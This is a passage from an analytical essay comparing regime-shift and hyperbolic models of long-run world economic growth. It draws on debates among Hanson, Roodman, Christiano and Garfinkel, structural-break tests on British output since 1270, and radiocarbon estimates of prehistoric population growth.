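The power of 2.4 for farming depends on population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE, which Garfinkel traced to a single speculative paragraph. These figures can't support a precise estimate of how abruptly farming changed growth.

The evidence for the hunting mode is weaker still, since only two of the 54 data points predate 10,000 BCE. One is the estimate of half a million people that appears to contain a multiplication error. As published, it implies that population doubled about once every 247,000 years before farming, close to Hanson's figure for the hunting mode. Correcting the error would leave no growth to measure. In *Testing My Growth Model*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says that one test of his model is whether capacity grew smoothly throughout the forager era, but acknowledges that the data for that era are poor.

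The same post describes the transitions between modes as similar in suddenness. That is hard to reconcile with powers of 2.4 and 0.094.

The industrial estimate uses better data, but the transition could look smoother than it was in any one place because countries industrialised at different times and world output averages them. The estimated industrial mode grows by 11.6 percent a year, far above the long-run growth rate of the United States. The low power may therefore reflect the spread of industry between countries more than any relationship between industry and farming.

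### What the models predicted

Hanson tested his models by refitting them to data ending in 1900. The plain sum of four terms then predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, close to the 37-fold growth in his series. The CES model predicted only 22-fold growth, because it put the midpoint of the industrial transition in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of the industrial doubling time changed only from 6.3 years to 6.4. Hanson concluded that the growth rates were more reliable than the dates.

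The CES model implies that world output grew about 2.7-fold between 2000 and 2019, and the plain sum implies about 2.4-fold. In Roodman's series, world output doubled over those years. Hanson's data included De Long's adjustment for new goods, so the fairer comparison adds 0.7 percentage points a year to Roodman's growth rate, which gives about 2.3-fold growth. The plain sum's estimate was again close, while the CES model's was much too high.

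Hanson's preferred model therefore overpredicts recent growth, as the single curve does. It predicted growth of about 5.5 percent a year by 2020, and rising. In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano said that slow modern growth would be surprising under Hanson's model too. Steady growth since the mid-twentieth century favours regimes only if the industrial transition is already over, as it is in the plain sum.

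### Counting constants

Hanson's two models each have eight adjustable constants, compared with three for a simple hyperbola and four for Roodman's model with shocks. The plain sum has two constants for each of its four terms, and the CES model has two for each of its three terms, plus two powers. A model with more constants can usually fit the same data more closely even when it is wrong, so a fair comparison has to penalize the extra constants.

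A model's likelihood is the probability it assigns to the observed data. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) is minus twice the logarithm of the likelihood, plus a penalty for each constant in the model. The penalty is the natural logarithm of the number of observations. A lower score is better. With 36 observations, as in Roodman's preferred series, each constant adds 3.58 points, so five extra constants add 17.9.

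Suppose a hyperbola has a typical error of 20 percent across 36 estimates of output. If the errors are independent and normally distributed on a logarithmic scale, the likelihood part of the score is 36 times the logarithm of the squared typical error, plus a constant that is the same for every model.

| Model | Constants | Typical error | Likelihood part | Penalty | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
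| Hyperbola | 3 | 20% | −115.9 | 10.8 | −105.1 |
| Regimes | 8 | 17% | −127.6 | 28.7 | −98.9 |
| Regimes | 8 | 15% | −136.6 | 28.7 | −107.9 |

If the regime model reduces the typical error to 17 percent, the hyperbola's BIC is still better by 6.2 points. BIC approximates a comparison of probabilities, and this gap is equivalent to odds of about 22 to 1 for the hyperbola. At 15 percent, the odds are about 4 to 1 for the regime model. The two models tie at an error of 15.6 percent. A regime model that cut errors by a quarter would therefore be preferable despite its five extra constants.

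Hanson's regimes fit his 54 data points far better than a simple hyperbola. The best hyperbola had an average error of 10 percent and became infinite in 2004, while the plain sum of exponentials had an average error of 1.8 percent and the CES model 1.7 percent. These can hardly be percentages of output, since a mode that doubles every 860 years grows by 17 percent over two centuries, and Kremer's population figures show no growth between 200 and 400 CE. But the ratio of the errors matters more than their units. If average errors are a fair guide to squared errors, the plain sum gains about 185 points of likelihood, against a penalty of 20 for its extra constants.

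That margin is much too large because the calculation treats the 54 errors as independent. Hanson saw fluctuations in them lasting 500 to 1,500 years, and many of the early figures come from the same few guesses. If the series contained only as much information as ten independent observations, the gain would be about 34 points and the penalty 12. BIC would still favor the regimes, but it is unreliable with eight constants and ten observations.

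The hyperbola that Hanson's model outperformed was a fixed path, which is the weakest form of the single-curve reading. Roodman's equation includes random shocks with lasting effects, so it could allow for much of what Hanson counted as error.

No published study appears to have fitted Roodman's kind of model and an equally random regime model to the same world series and scored both with a penalty for extra constants. Christiano predicted, without reporting a calculation, that Roodman's model would do better in such a comparison on Chinese population data, despite having fewer constants, if both models allowed for measurement errors. The nearest formal work concerns productivity, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) compared two non-hyperbolic models, constant yearly increments and constant percentage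 growth, and found strong evidence for constant increments.

### The argument over which reading is simpler

When the data don't clearly favor one of two models, the choice between them depends on how plausible each was before the data were considered. Christiano and Garfinkel debated this at length in 2020.

Christiano thought that continuous acceleration with random shocks was the simpler idea. He did not find two sudden jumps a more natural starting assumption than a growth rate that drifts upward irregularly, and three exponentials need more constants. Another commenter found the argument about constants only mildly persuasive, because evidence about similar systems could easily outweigh it. Christiano replied that his point was more basic. Even someone who thinks regimes are as likely as a single curve must divide the probability of regimes among all possible growth rates and transition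 dates, so any particular set of three exponentials is less probable than a particular curve with fewer constants. The commenter accepted this reasoning, which also underlies the BIC's penalty for extra constants.

His second objection was that three exponentials fit the period after 1500 "terribly". He saw continuous acceleration in the only centuries for which Garfinkel considered the data at all reliable. Hanson's own results support this objection for a plain sum of exponentials, where three terms were not enough.

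Garfinkel answered that a transition need not look like the sum of two exponentials, especially for the whole world, where new methods spread unevenly. The period also began with an unusual event, the arrival of potatoes and maize in the Old World from the Americas, which many historians think caused much of the population growth. A few centuries of rising growth could therefore be a single drawn-out transition.

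This defence is reasonable, but if a transition can take any shape, the regime model no longer predicts what happens between 1500 and 1900. Hanson's powers restore a prediction by adding a constant for each transition. This answers the complaint about fit but strengthens the complaint about constants.

Christiano also thought people took three exponentials seriously because of a folk belief that the agricultural and industrial revolutions were distinct events. In his view, critics who dismissed ancient population figures as guesswork could not rely on equally shaky stories to support their alternative. Garfinkel called this a fair point and agreed that historians have many competing narratives, all based on limited evidence. But he noted that these narratives draw on much more than estimates of world output.

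Garfinkel was most persuaded by how differently the three kinds of economy seemed to work. For much of the forager era, growth may have come mainly from human evolution. Farmers increased output by clearing land, spreading and breeding crops, acquiring draft animals and finding small improvements through practice. Industrial economies have organised research, mass education and modern finance, which earlier ones almost entirely lacked. He also pointed to countries today where bad institutions hold growth very low for decades, and growth surges once that obstacle is removed. Premodern economies might have had many such obstacles at once.

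Christiano thought that a long list of differences favoured gradual change. If seven separate factors affect growth and each changes at its own time, total growth changes gradually. A jump requires them to change together, which would need explaining. Garfinkel replied that people can have good grounds for believing the changes coincided without knowing the reason. He also thought some of the changes caused others. He cited as an example the economic historian Robert Allen's account of Britain, in which expanding trade raised wages, high wages and cheap coal made labour-saving machines worth inventing, and the machines made growth self-sustaining.

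Christiano responded that he mostly wanted to forecast the rise in growth before such a tipping point. If trade had already sped up growth for two or three centuries, the acceleration came before the supposed cause of the new regime.

They were much closer on farming, where Christiano accepted that a sharp change could occur in principle. Total food is the sum of what people find and what they grow. If found food barely changes while cultivated food grows steadily, total growth speeds up when cultivated food becomes a large share of the total. This is a simple version of Hanson's model, and it agrees with his finding that farming brought the sharper transition. They disagreed mainly about industry, where Hanson's preferred fit is smooth.

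Garfinkel concluded that the two readings were at least comparably plausible and said he did not hold his view firmly. Christiano provisionally accepted that the data could not show whether growth had been accelerating much before the industrial revolution. The simplicity argument therefore gives the single curve a modest advantage, which good data on the farming era could easily overturn.

### S-curves and ceilings

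If each growth regime follows an S-curve, growth should slow before the next breakthrough. Some of the apparent evidence for this slowdown comes from plotting time on a logarithmic scale. If the scale shows years before 2050, the stretch from 10,000 to 1,000 is as wide as the stretch from 1,000 to 100. An economy that doubles every 909 years doubles about ten times in the first stretch but only once in the second, so its steady growth looks like a steep rise that levels off. Hanson suspected that this was why several authors had described exponential growth as a burst followed by stability.

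*Additive Growth* (Philippon 2023) offers better evidence for slowing growth within regimes. It found that productivity in the distant past followed straight lines, with the yearly increment becoming larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Along a straight line, the percentage growth rate falls as the level rises, and it jumps when the line gets steeper, as the S-curve version requires. But three jumps in under three centuries do not match a single industrial revolution, and productivity growth can slow while total output accelerates because the population is growing faster.

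The commenters also disagreed about individual industries. One described a typical industry as growing quickly, levelling off and often declining. Christiano thought this was true of adoption, which cannot exceed 100 percent, but not of productivity, because farming, manufacturing, batteries and semiconductors had all improved fairly steadily for decades or longer. The first commenter answered that S-curves do not have to add up to a smooth total. If their sizes are unequal enough, a few very large ones account for most of the growth. Measuring the size of innovations could in principle test this, but neither commenter had such measurements for the farming era.

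Garfinkel's preferred version, in which growth varies irregularly below a ceiling that rises with each era, is harder to test. It implies that the fastest growth within the farming era should not have increased with the size of the economy. Kremer's figures fit this for a long time. Population growth reached a peak after 1000 BCE and did not exceed it until two thousand years later, when there were more than five times as many people. With a scale exponent of 0.55, expected growth would have risen 2.5-fold over that period. A ceiling easily explains the pattern, but so does a run of bad shocks, and the figure for the earlier peak comes from the weakest part of the series.

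### What would start a new regime

Roodman was open to the idea that growth accelerated in episodes, but he objected in a comment on Garfinkel's post that he had seen no simple theory that produces such episodes. He meant a theory made up of one or a few differential equations that describe how the economy's present state determines its next change. The hyperbola follows from one such equation, whereas a list of dated regimes does not explain why any of them began.

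Roodman's paper points out that a system of linear equations can generate Hanson's plain sum, with each mode growing at its own constant rate. But every mode then has to exist from the beginning, so the industrial mode would already have been growing among ape-like ancestors two million years ago. This can't be taken literally. In 1903, world output was worth several billion subsistence incomes, and the industrial mode made up about half of it. If we halve the industrial mode's output for every 15 years we go back, it falls below one person's subsistence by the early fifteenth century.

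A workable model therefore needs a rule for when a new mode can start. Hanson suggested that a new mode might be impossible until the economy reaches some minimum size, density or level of technology. Alternatively, an economy might get chances to discover a new mode in proportion to its size. Either rule would produce the staircase he saw when he plotted growth against output.

These rules make the two readings more alike, because both make faster growth depend on scale. In the CES model, output doubled 8.9 times under hunting, and the growth rate then doubled 7.9 times. Output doubled another 7.6 times under farming before the growth rate doubled 7.2 times. A single curve through these steps would have a scale exponent of about 0.9, even though growth within each step does not depend on scale. If the steps continued in the same proportions, each regime would be far shorter than the last,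 and output would become infinite at a finite date, as it does on a hyperbolic curve. Roodman noted that Hanson's approach has the same result if extended beyond the one further regime that Hanson forecast. However, the proportions come from only two transitions, and the second assumes an industrial growth rate that the world economy has never reached.

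## Tests for breaks in annual national records

If growth came in regimes, a long enough record should contain dates when the growth rate made a lasting change. Economists look for such dates with structural-break tests.

The usual starting point is the logarithm of output, in which steady growth appears as a straight line. The researcher fits one line to the whole series, then picks a candidate date and fits separate lines before and after it. Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so the question is whether the improvement is larger than chance would produce. Suppose there are 100 observations, and the squared errors add up to 10 with one line and 9.2 with two. The standard statistic is

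F = ((10 − 9.2) / 2) / (9.2 / 96) = 4.2

The 2 is the number of extra constants, and the 96 is the number of observations minus the four constants in the two lines. If there were no break and the errors were independent, F would exceed about 3.1 only 5 percent of the time. Someone who had chosen the date in advance could therefore conclude that the trend had changed.

That threshold is too low for someone who tried every date and kept the one with the highest F. Twenty independent tests at the 5 percent level have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. Tests at neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the actual chance is lower. Even so, a break found by searching needs a much higher F, and the 4.2 in this example would no longer be enough.

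*Estimating and Testing Linear Models with Multiple Structural Changes* (Bai and Perron, 1995) extended the method to several breaks at unknown dates. The extended method chooses the dates that give the smallest total squared error. Three breaks can divide 600 annual observations in almost 36 million ways, but those divisions are built from only about 180,000 different segments, so a computer can fit each segment once and combine the results. To choose the number of breaks, the researcher tests one break against none, then two against one, and stops when another break doesn't reduce the error enough. *Computation and analysis of multiple structural change models* (Bai and Perron, 2003) also covered confidence intervals for the dates.

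The method requires enough observations close to each break, which the world series does not have. Roodman's preferred series has 36 dates in twelve thousand years and none between 1700 and 1820, so a jump in 1710 and a jump in 1810 could produce the same data. Interpolation is also a problem, because a test can detect the date when a compiler changed sources or rules. Kremer tested for breaks in world population, but only at a few dates he had chosen.

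England has much better records. *British Economic Growth, 1270–1870* (Broadberry, Campbell, Klein and colleagues, 2015) estimates output for every year from the output of farming, industry and services, covering England up to 1700 and Great Britain afterwards. These estimates are still reconstructions, and the economic historian Gregory Clark got very different results using wages, rents and other incomes. He estimated that income per person was no higher at the time of the Industrial Revolution than 400 years earlier.

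### British output since 1270

Crafts and Mills (2017), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, extended the Broadberry series to 1913 and fitted straight trends with breaks between them. They chose the break dates by eye, guided by the historical account in Broadberry's book, and checked that nearby dates did not fit better. They did not use an automatic search like Bai and Perron's because they thought the properties of such methods were still uncertain when one year's error affects the next, as it does in these data.

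| Series | Period | Growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | 1270–1348 | 0 | – |
| | 1353–1476 | −0.15% | −0.19 to −0.11 |
| | 1477–1781 | 0.60% | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| | 1782–1913 | 2.04% | 2.00 to 2.08 |
| GDP per person | 1270–1663, outside the plague years | 0.03% | 0.00 to 0.06 |
| | 1664–1707 | 0.84% | 0.68 to 1.00 |
| | 1708–1822 | 0.27% | 0.21 to 0.33 |
| | 1823–1913 | 1.03% | 0.97 to 1.09 |

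The Black Death of 1348 to 1352 lowered total output by 27 percent and raised output per person by 36 percent, but output per person grew at the same rate before and after it.

The growth in total output after the 1476 break was partly a recovery from the plague, although the break looks like the start of modern growth. On the fitted trend, GDP regained its pre-plague level only around 1560. Between 1348 and 1781, it grew an average of about 0.3 percent a year, half the rate the table gives for the last three centuries of that period.

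Growth in output per person rose sharply after 1663, but total output stayed on the same trend from 1477 to 1781. The two sets of trends imply that population growth fell from nearly 0.6 percent a year to about −0.2 percent. The 1663 break is therefore weak evidence of a new regime in total output, the measure at issue in the dispute over world growth.

The intervals in the table also understate the real uncertainty. Crafts and Mills assumed that the Broadberry figures were reliable, that the break dates were known, and that growth was constant between breaks. When they let trend growth change gradually, its standard error was around 0.8 percentage points for most of the period, and no difference between periods was statistically significant at the usual levels. The intervals in the table are narrow largely because of the assumption of constant growth.

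Crafts and Mills report that Greasley, Madsen and Wohar (2013), using the same output estimates extended to 2011, required exactly two breaks and placed them in 1582 and 1853. Neither date is close to the ones Crafts and Mills chose.

### Productivity estimated from wages and plague

In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity, or output for given inputs, for each decade from the 1250s to the 1860s. Their main data were wages and population, which are among the best-measured series for this period.

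When land is fixed, extra workers push wages down, so wages alone are a poor guide to productivity. In their simplest model,

log wage = constant + log productivity − α × log population

The constant α measures how strongly population affects wages. Bouscasse and colleagues estimated it from the Black Death, which killed a large part of the population for reasons that had nothing to do with wages. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s and got α = 0.70. At that value, halving the population raises wages by 62 percent with no change in productivity, so only a larger rise counts as a gain in productivity.

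Between 1300 and 1450, the population halved and wages rose. Both then moved back, and by 1630 they were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Any lasting gain in productivity would have left wages higher at the same population, so there was probably little or none over this period. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which suggests productivity growth.

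Bouscasse and colleagues allowed two breaks in the average growth rate. They fixed one at 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and searched for the other between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, though the simplest model gave only a 59 percent probability that the break came before 1640 and 73 percent that it came before 1680. The most likely date was also 1600 in more complex versions of the model.

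Before 1600, estimated growth was zero in every version. The later rates depend on what else the model includes:

| Model | Growth per decade, 1600 to about 1800 | Growth per decade from 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 4% (2 to 10) | 19% (17 to 22) |
| Capital added | 3% (1 to 5) | 16% (11 to 20) |
| Capital added, land becoming less important | 2% (1 to 4) | 5% (3 to 8) |

The ranges are 95 percent intervals. Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version, in which growth rises from zero to 2 percent and then to 5 percent per decade. The abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's blog post *When Did Growth Begin?* (2021), gives 4 percent per decade from 1600 to 1810, followed by a rapid acceleration. Another earlier draft of *When Did Growth Begin?* gives 3 percent up to 1760 and 6 percent from 1770. The start around 1600 is stable across versions, but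 the size and date of the later change vary.

The small final break does not mean that the Industrial Revolution was small, because the preferred model does not count growth from escaping the limits of land as productivity. The responsiveness of output to land fell from 0.54 before industrialization to 0.29 by 1860, as coal replaced energy from crops, animals and wood. Coal use in England and Wales rose twentyfold between 1700 and 1850. The regime reading requires this kind of change in how an economy works, although this one took about a century.

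The estimate of zero productivity growth before 1600 is only weak evidence against a single hyperbolic curve, because its interval runs from −1 to 1 percent per decade in the preferred model. At steady wages, productivity growth of 1 percent per decade would support population growth of about 0.18 percent a year, more than twice the world average between 1 CE and 1600 in Kremer's data. Bouscasse and colleagues note that their interval also includes the productivity growth implied by Kremer's figures for 1200 to 1500, about 0.4 percent per decade. Their method can detect a change as large as the one in the seventeenth century, but it cannot distinguish stagnation from the slow medieval growth that a hyperbolic curve predicts.

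Decade-by-decade data can contain false breaks too. Bouscasse and colleagues found that an error in Clark's 2010 productivity series created a spurious fall of about 22 percent between 1540 and 1550.

### Industrial output and the meaning of a shock

In *Structural change and unit root testing*, Greasley and Oxley (1994) divided British industrial production from 1700 to 1913 into three phases and identified the middle one, 1780 to 1851, as the Industrial Revolution. They separated the phases by whether output returned to its old trend after a shock, rather than by growth rates alone.

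Greasley and Oxley argued that shocks had lasting effects during the Industrial Revolution but faded in the phases before and after it. In *Technological Epochs and British Industrial Production, 1700-1992* (1996), they also found that shocks were much more persistent during the Industrial Revolution than in the twentieth century. This could be a sign of a distinct regime in which inventions permanently changed what industry could produce.

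Crafts and Mills disagreed, arguing that an industrial revolution should mean a large rise in trend growth, whether or not shocks had lasting effects. In the newer data, they estimated that industrial output grew by 0.67 percent a year from 1447 to 1781 (95 percent interval 0.65 to 0.69) and by 2.66 percent a year afterwards (2.61 to 2.71). With a straight trend, they too could not rule out that shocks between 1782 and 1851 had lasting effects. But a curved trend fitted the years after 1781 better, and with it the evidence for lasting effects disappeared.

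On the curved trend, growth in industrial output rose to a peak of 2.99 percent a year in 1842 and then declined. Growth in total GDP peaked at 2.27 percent in 1857. The intervals around these peak rates, 2.43 to 3.55 percent and 1.93 to 2.61 percent, are much wider than those for the straight trends.

### A shift or a drawn-out acceleration

Neither a single hyperbolic curve nor a few regime shifts would predict the English record. Growth was very low for centuries, so the increase after 1600 looks like a departure from the earlier pattern. But productivity growth then increased in two steps about two hundred years apart, and the best description of total output after 1781 is a gradual rise followed by a slow decline. Several modest increases are closer to a drawn-out acceleration than to a single jump.

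Growth per person fell by two thirds after 1707. Supporters of regimes who treat the years from about 1600 to the 1820s as one long transition must explain why this slowdown came in the middle of it. Supporters of the single curve have similar trouble with the slowdown, and with the decline in British growth after the 1850s, when the economy was larger than ever.

Pereira (2010) applied break tests to individual British industries and found that growth sped up in most of them, not just in cotton and iron. This gives some support to the regime-shift reading, because such a broad change suggests a common cause. But it would support an abrupt shift only if the breaks came close together, and Pereira describes acceleration throughout the Industrial Revolution.

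### From one country to the world

A break in England's growth rate would at first have barely changed the growth of world output. England had about 5.2 million people in 1700, less than 1 percent of the world's population. If its share of world output was similar, a jump in English growth from 0.1 to 2 percent a year would have raised world growth by less than 0.02 percentage points.

Even abrupt changes in large economies can add up to a gradual change in their combined output. Suppose four economies start at the same size and each grows at 0.1 percent a year. One jumps to 2 percent growth in year 0, and the others do the same, one at a time, in years 50, 100 and 150.

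| Period | Economies growing at 2% | Average yearly growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Before year 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| Years 0–50 | 1 | 0.76% |
| Years 50–100 | 2 | 1.50% |
| Years 100–150 | 3 | 1.89% |
| After year 150 | 4 | 2.00% |

Total growth also rises between the jumps. Just after year 0, the fast economy makes up a quarter of the total, so the total grows at about 0.58 percent a year. By year 50, before the next economy changes, the fast economy's share has risen to 46 percent and total growth to 0.97 percent. The jumps shrink from 0.48 percentage points at year 0 to 0.07 at year 150 because the late economies are by then a small part of the total. Observations fifty years apart would show fairly smooth acceleration over a century and a half, even though no individual economy accelerated smoothly.

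Unlike hyperbolic growth, this acceleration comes to an end, because growth levels off as it approaches 2 percent.

Staggered industrialization of this kind may be why industry becomes the larger part of the world economy only in 2020 in Hanson's preferred model, but it cannot explain all of the model's estimates. British trend growth never rose much above 2 percent a year before 1914, far below the nearly 12 percent that Hanson estimated for industry. Countries that industrialize late can copy existing methods and grow faster than Britain did, but they slow down once they have caught up.

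British growth also increased gradually, and delays between countries can't explain that. Delays between regions and industries within Britain might, but the regime shift would then have to be sudden within individual regions or industries, and would be weaker evidence about the path of world output.

### Breaks on a noisy hyperbolic path

A detected break in one country's record is also compatible with a single hyperbolic process. The usual test compares a trend that breaks with a trend that never changes. The growth rate on a hyperbolic curve changes continuously, so with enough data the test will reject a constant trend and approximate the curve with several straight pieces, even if there was no break.

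British GDP grew 3.4 times as fast in 1782–1913 as in 1477–1781. On the fitted trend, output at the midpoint of the later period was about 9.7 times its level at the midpoint of the earlier one. With a scale exponent of 0.55, that increase would make growth about 3.5 times as fast without any break. The close match is partly luck, since the earlier period includes the recovery from the plague. Under the ideas explanation, British growth should also depend on everyone whose inventions reached Britain, not just on the size of the British economy. But the size of the increase in growth in 1781 does not rule out a smooth curve.

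Random shocks make the two readings even harder to tell apart, because a run of favorable shocks can look like the start of a faster regime. Breaks are also common in historical series. Casson and Fry (2011), in *Revolutionary change and structural breaks*, found evidence of them in nearly half of the British wage and price series they examined, covering 1264 to 1913.

The results of Crafts and Mills's tests on GDP per person depend heavily on which breaks the researcher allows. When they fitted a single trend to the years after 1663, they found no evidence that shocks faded (p = 0.92). When they split the same years at 1707 and 1822, shocks appeared to fade in every segment. They concluded that the breaks were real and that ignoring them gives a misleading result. Greasley and Oxley (2010) explain in *Cliometrics and Time Series Econometrics* that when a test leaves out a real break, the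 break tends to look like the effect of lasting shocks.

If shocks last, output wanders away from any straight line. A researcher who places breaks wherever it has wandered will find that the remaining errors are short-lived, and may wrongly conclude that the shocks are too. Tests therefore need different thresholds depending on whether the break dates came from outside knowledge or from the series itself. Crafts and Mills began with a historical account, but that account was based on the same output estimates, so their evidence against lasting shocks is weaker than the p-values imply.

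Kejriwal and Perron (2009) developed a way to count breaks in a trend that works whether shocks fade or last. This removes one source of error, but the method still assumes a straight trend between breaks. A test that could distinguish a single hyperbolic curve from a few regime shifts would start from a hyperbolic curve with lasting shocks, then check whether adding a break improves the fit by more than chance and the search over break dates would explain.

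## Archaeological and regional evidence on growth before 1700

England's annual output estimates begin in 1270, when most of the farming era was over. The case that world growth was already accelerating rests largely on three population figures from Kremer's table: 4 million people in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500. Population growth therefore averaged 0.037 percent a year before 1 CE and 0.061 percent from then until 1500, as expected if growth followed a single hyperbolic curve.

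But an error in the figure for 1 CE pushes the two growth rates in opposite directions.

| Population in 1 CE | Growth per year, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Growth per year, 1 to 1500 |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million (Kremer) | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 231 million | 0.041% | 0.041% |
| 255 million (Kremer plus half) | 0.042% | 0.034% |

An error of 36 percent is enough to remove the acceleration, and an error of 50 percent would reverse it. Both are well within HYDE's stated error range for that date.

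Christiano's argument from compounding is sensitive to the same figure. He got his 13,000-fold result by assuming fivefold growth between 1 CE and 1700. In Kremer's table, population grew only 3.6-fold over that period, which at the same rate implies about 1,800-fold growth over the ten thousand years before 1 CE. The 2.5-fold growth from 1 CE to 1500 implies about 450-fold. If there were 255 million people in 1 CE, growth up to 1500 implies only 30-fold growth before 1 CE, less than the 64-fold growth that would then have taken place.

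In the discussion under *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Christiano pointed out that discarding the uncertain figures for 1 to 1500 also removes some of the best evidence against a single hyperbolic curve, because growth in those centuries was slower than the curve predicts. On a curve with a scale exponent of 0.55, growth should have been roughly 3.6 times as fast after 1 CE as before it, but in Kremer's figures it was only 1.6 times as fast.

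### From dated remains to a population curve

Archaeologists can use carbon-dated remains to compare population sizes across periods without relying on the old guesses. Plants and animals take in carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, which decays at a known rate after they die. The amount left in a piece of charcoal or bone therefore gives its age. If more people leave behind more hearths and rubbish, periods with many dated remains probably had larger populations.

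Zahid, Robinson and Kelly, in *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record*, applied this idea to 7,900 dates from Wyoming and Colorado. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Calibrate each date. The amount of carbon-14 in the atmosphere has varied, so a laboratory measurement corresponds to a range of possible calendar years, some more probable than others.
2. Add up the probabilities from all the dates, year by year. The resulting curve rises where many remains probably belong. It shows relative population, not the number of people.
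3. Correct for lost remains. Older material has had longer to rot or erode, so the researchers raise the older part of the curve.
4. Take the logarithm of the curve and fit a straight line to it. The slope is the average growth rate.

Zahid and colleagues found population growth of 0.041 percent a year between about 11,000 and 4000 BCE, with a standard error of 0.003. The standard error does not account for every choice in their procedure. For example, their correction for lost remains raises the estimate for the oldest part of this period by a factor of 2.4 relative to the youngest. Without it, the estimated growth rate would be about 0.053 percent. They say their results are not sensitive to the correction, which is fair when comparing them with modern growth of 1 percent a year. But the correction changes the rate by about 0.012 percentage points, half the difference between Kremer's rates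 before and after 1 CE.

### What else can change the number of dates

Archaeological remains disappear at different rates in different places. A flood may bury and protect one settlement while erosion destroys another. Contreras and Codding treat landscape preservation as a source of bias in population estimates. Because this bias varies from valley to valley, a single worldwide correction can't remove it.

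Archaeologists also choose what to date, so a famous site may have dozens of dates and an ordinary village only one. *Climate stability and low population pressure predict peaceful interactions*, a 2025 study of the Central Andes, deals with this by grouping dates from the same site that fall within about 200 years of each other. According to the study, this grouping may underrepresent large and urban sites. A town that grows from 500 people to 50,000 may still count as one occupied site, so as people moved into cities, the method could have missed some of the acceleration that the single curve predicts.

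Changes in how people lived can have the opposite effect. *A Bayesian approach to technological emergence, climate variability, and demographic stability* (2026) compiled 2,083 radiocarbon dates from Colombia and treated them as a measure of human activity rather than population. More dates could reflect more people, wider trading networks, harder work or more frequent use of the same places, and these causes cannot be separated using the dates alone. Christiano also expected that he would not trust radiocarbon evidence about changes in growth when people were changing how they lived and what they made, as they did during the shift to farming.

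Better statistical methods solve only part of the problem. *A New Approach to Radiocarbon Summarisation* (2025) replaces the summed curve with a model in which dated samples occur at random, at a rate that can change at unknown times. This should help separate real changes from noise and calibration distortions. However, a change in how often samples occur corresponds to a change in population level, while the hyperbolic and regime-shift readings disagree about changes in population's growth rate, which are harder to detect.

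According to the Andean study, critics have attacked the use of dates as population data almost as widely as researchers have used it. The study still describes the method as indispensable because no other population measure is so readily available across regions and long periods. Other studies use dates more cautiously. *How climate, Indigenous people, and fire shaped Brazil's Araucaria Forests* (2026), for example, uses 261 dates only for a broad overview of the archaeological record.

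### A steady rate across continents

Zahid and colleagues compared their growth rate for Wyoming and Colorado with rates from other radiocarbon studies of North America, Australia and Europe. All were close to 0.04 percent a year, which doubles a population in about 1,700 years. The Europeans were farming or starting to farm during the period studied, while the people of Wyoming and Colorado were foragers. Zahid and colleagues concluded that farming had not raised the long-run growth rate, and that the global climate or human biology had probably regulated growth instead.

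This evidence fits neither reading well. At 0.041 percent a year, a population grows about eighteenfold in seven thousand years. In the hyperbolic reading, with a scale exponent of 0.55, its growth rate should then be nearly five times as high, so the logarithm of population should curve upward noticeably. In the regime reading, farming is usually the event that raised growth, but here the farmers grew no faster than the foragers.

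This result warrants caution because Zahid and colleagues chose the period in which the Wyoming and Colorado curve clearly looked exponential. Between 4000 and 1000 BCE, the curve levelled off and then declined, perhaps because people moved away. They also counted agreement with HYDE's estimates as an independent check, although those estimates largely repeat older guesses. Yakovenko's early exponential phase has nearly the same growth rate, 0.036 percent, but he fitted it to HYDE too.

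Despite the agreement, the timing of growth also differs. In Kremer's table, world population rises only from 4 million to 5 million between 10,000 and 5000 BCE. At the radiocarbon rate of 0.04 percent a year, it would have grown more than sevenfold. If that rate applied worldwide, growth was much faster at the start of the farming era than the standard series suggests, and some of the later acceleration in that series did not happen.

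A constant growth rate can't explain the whole period up to industrialization. Zahid and colleagues start from a world population of about 1 billion in 1800. If it had grown by 0.04 percent a year until then, there would have been nearly 490 million people in 1 CE, almost three times Kremer's figure. Starting instead from 425 million in 1500 gives about 233 million in 1 CE, which is quite possible. The evidence is therefore compatible with steady growth until about 1500 followed by a sharp increase, but also with a gentle acceleration that began earlier.

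Using survival rates from modern hunter-gatherers, Zahid and colleagues also estimated that growth of 0.04 percent a year requires 4.11 births per woman. At 4.15 births, the growth rate doubles. Archaeologists could not detect such a small difference in births from skeletons or settlements, even though doubling the growth rate is a larger change than the one between Kremer's two periods.

### Surges in particular regions

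Population growth rates varied widely around the long-run average. In Wyoming and Colorado, population growth or decline over a century was often more than ten times the long-run rate. *Multicentennial cycles in continental demography synchronous with solar activity and climate stability* found that regional growth rates in Europe were mostly below 0.5 percent a year, still many times the long-run average. It identified two booms between about 6200 and 5200 BCE, separated by a period of almost no growth.

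In several of the radiocarbon datasets Garfinkel examined, population grew rapidly within a particular millennium, and the researchers typically linked this growth to the start of intensive agriculture in the region. Garfinkel gave these surges particular weight. Roodman called this his favourite part of Garfinkel's work because it suggested that farming, like industry, had brought distinct accelerations to different places.

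Other evidence also supports a connection between population growth and farming. Growing populations have more children, so their cemeteries usually contain a higher proportion of young skeletons. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* found that the median proportion was 0.16 among foragers and 0.27 among early farmers. The proportion rose for about 720 years after farming arrived, then stayed relatively stable for nearly 1,000 years. *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* found that population growth in Kyushu, in southern Japan, changed considerably about a century after the first evidence of rice farming.

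But the surges did not last. In *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, 5,263 dates from the central Mediterranean show growth that began around 6100 BCE and peaked around 5500 BCE. A decline of about a thousand years followed, and then several abrupt peaks and troughs. *A model of long-term population growth* describes a similar sequence in many regions, in which farming allowed the land to support more people, population rose, and births and deaths moved back towards balance within a few centuries.

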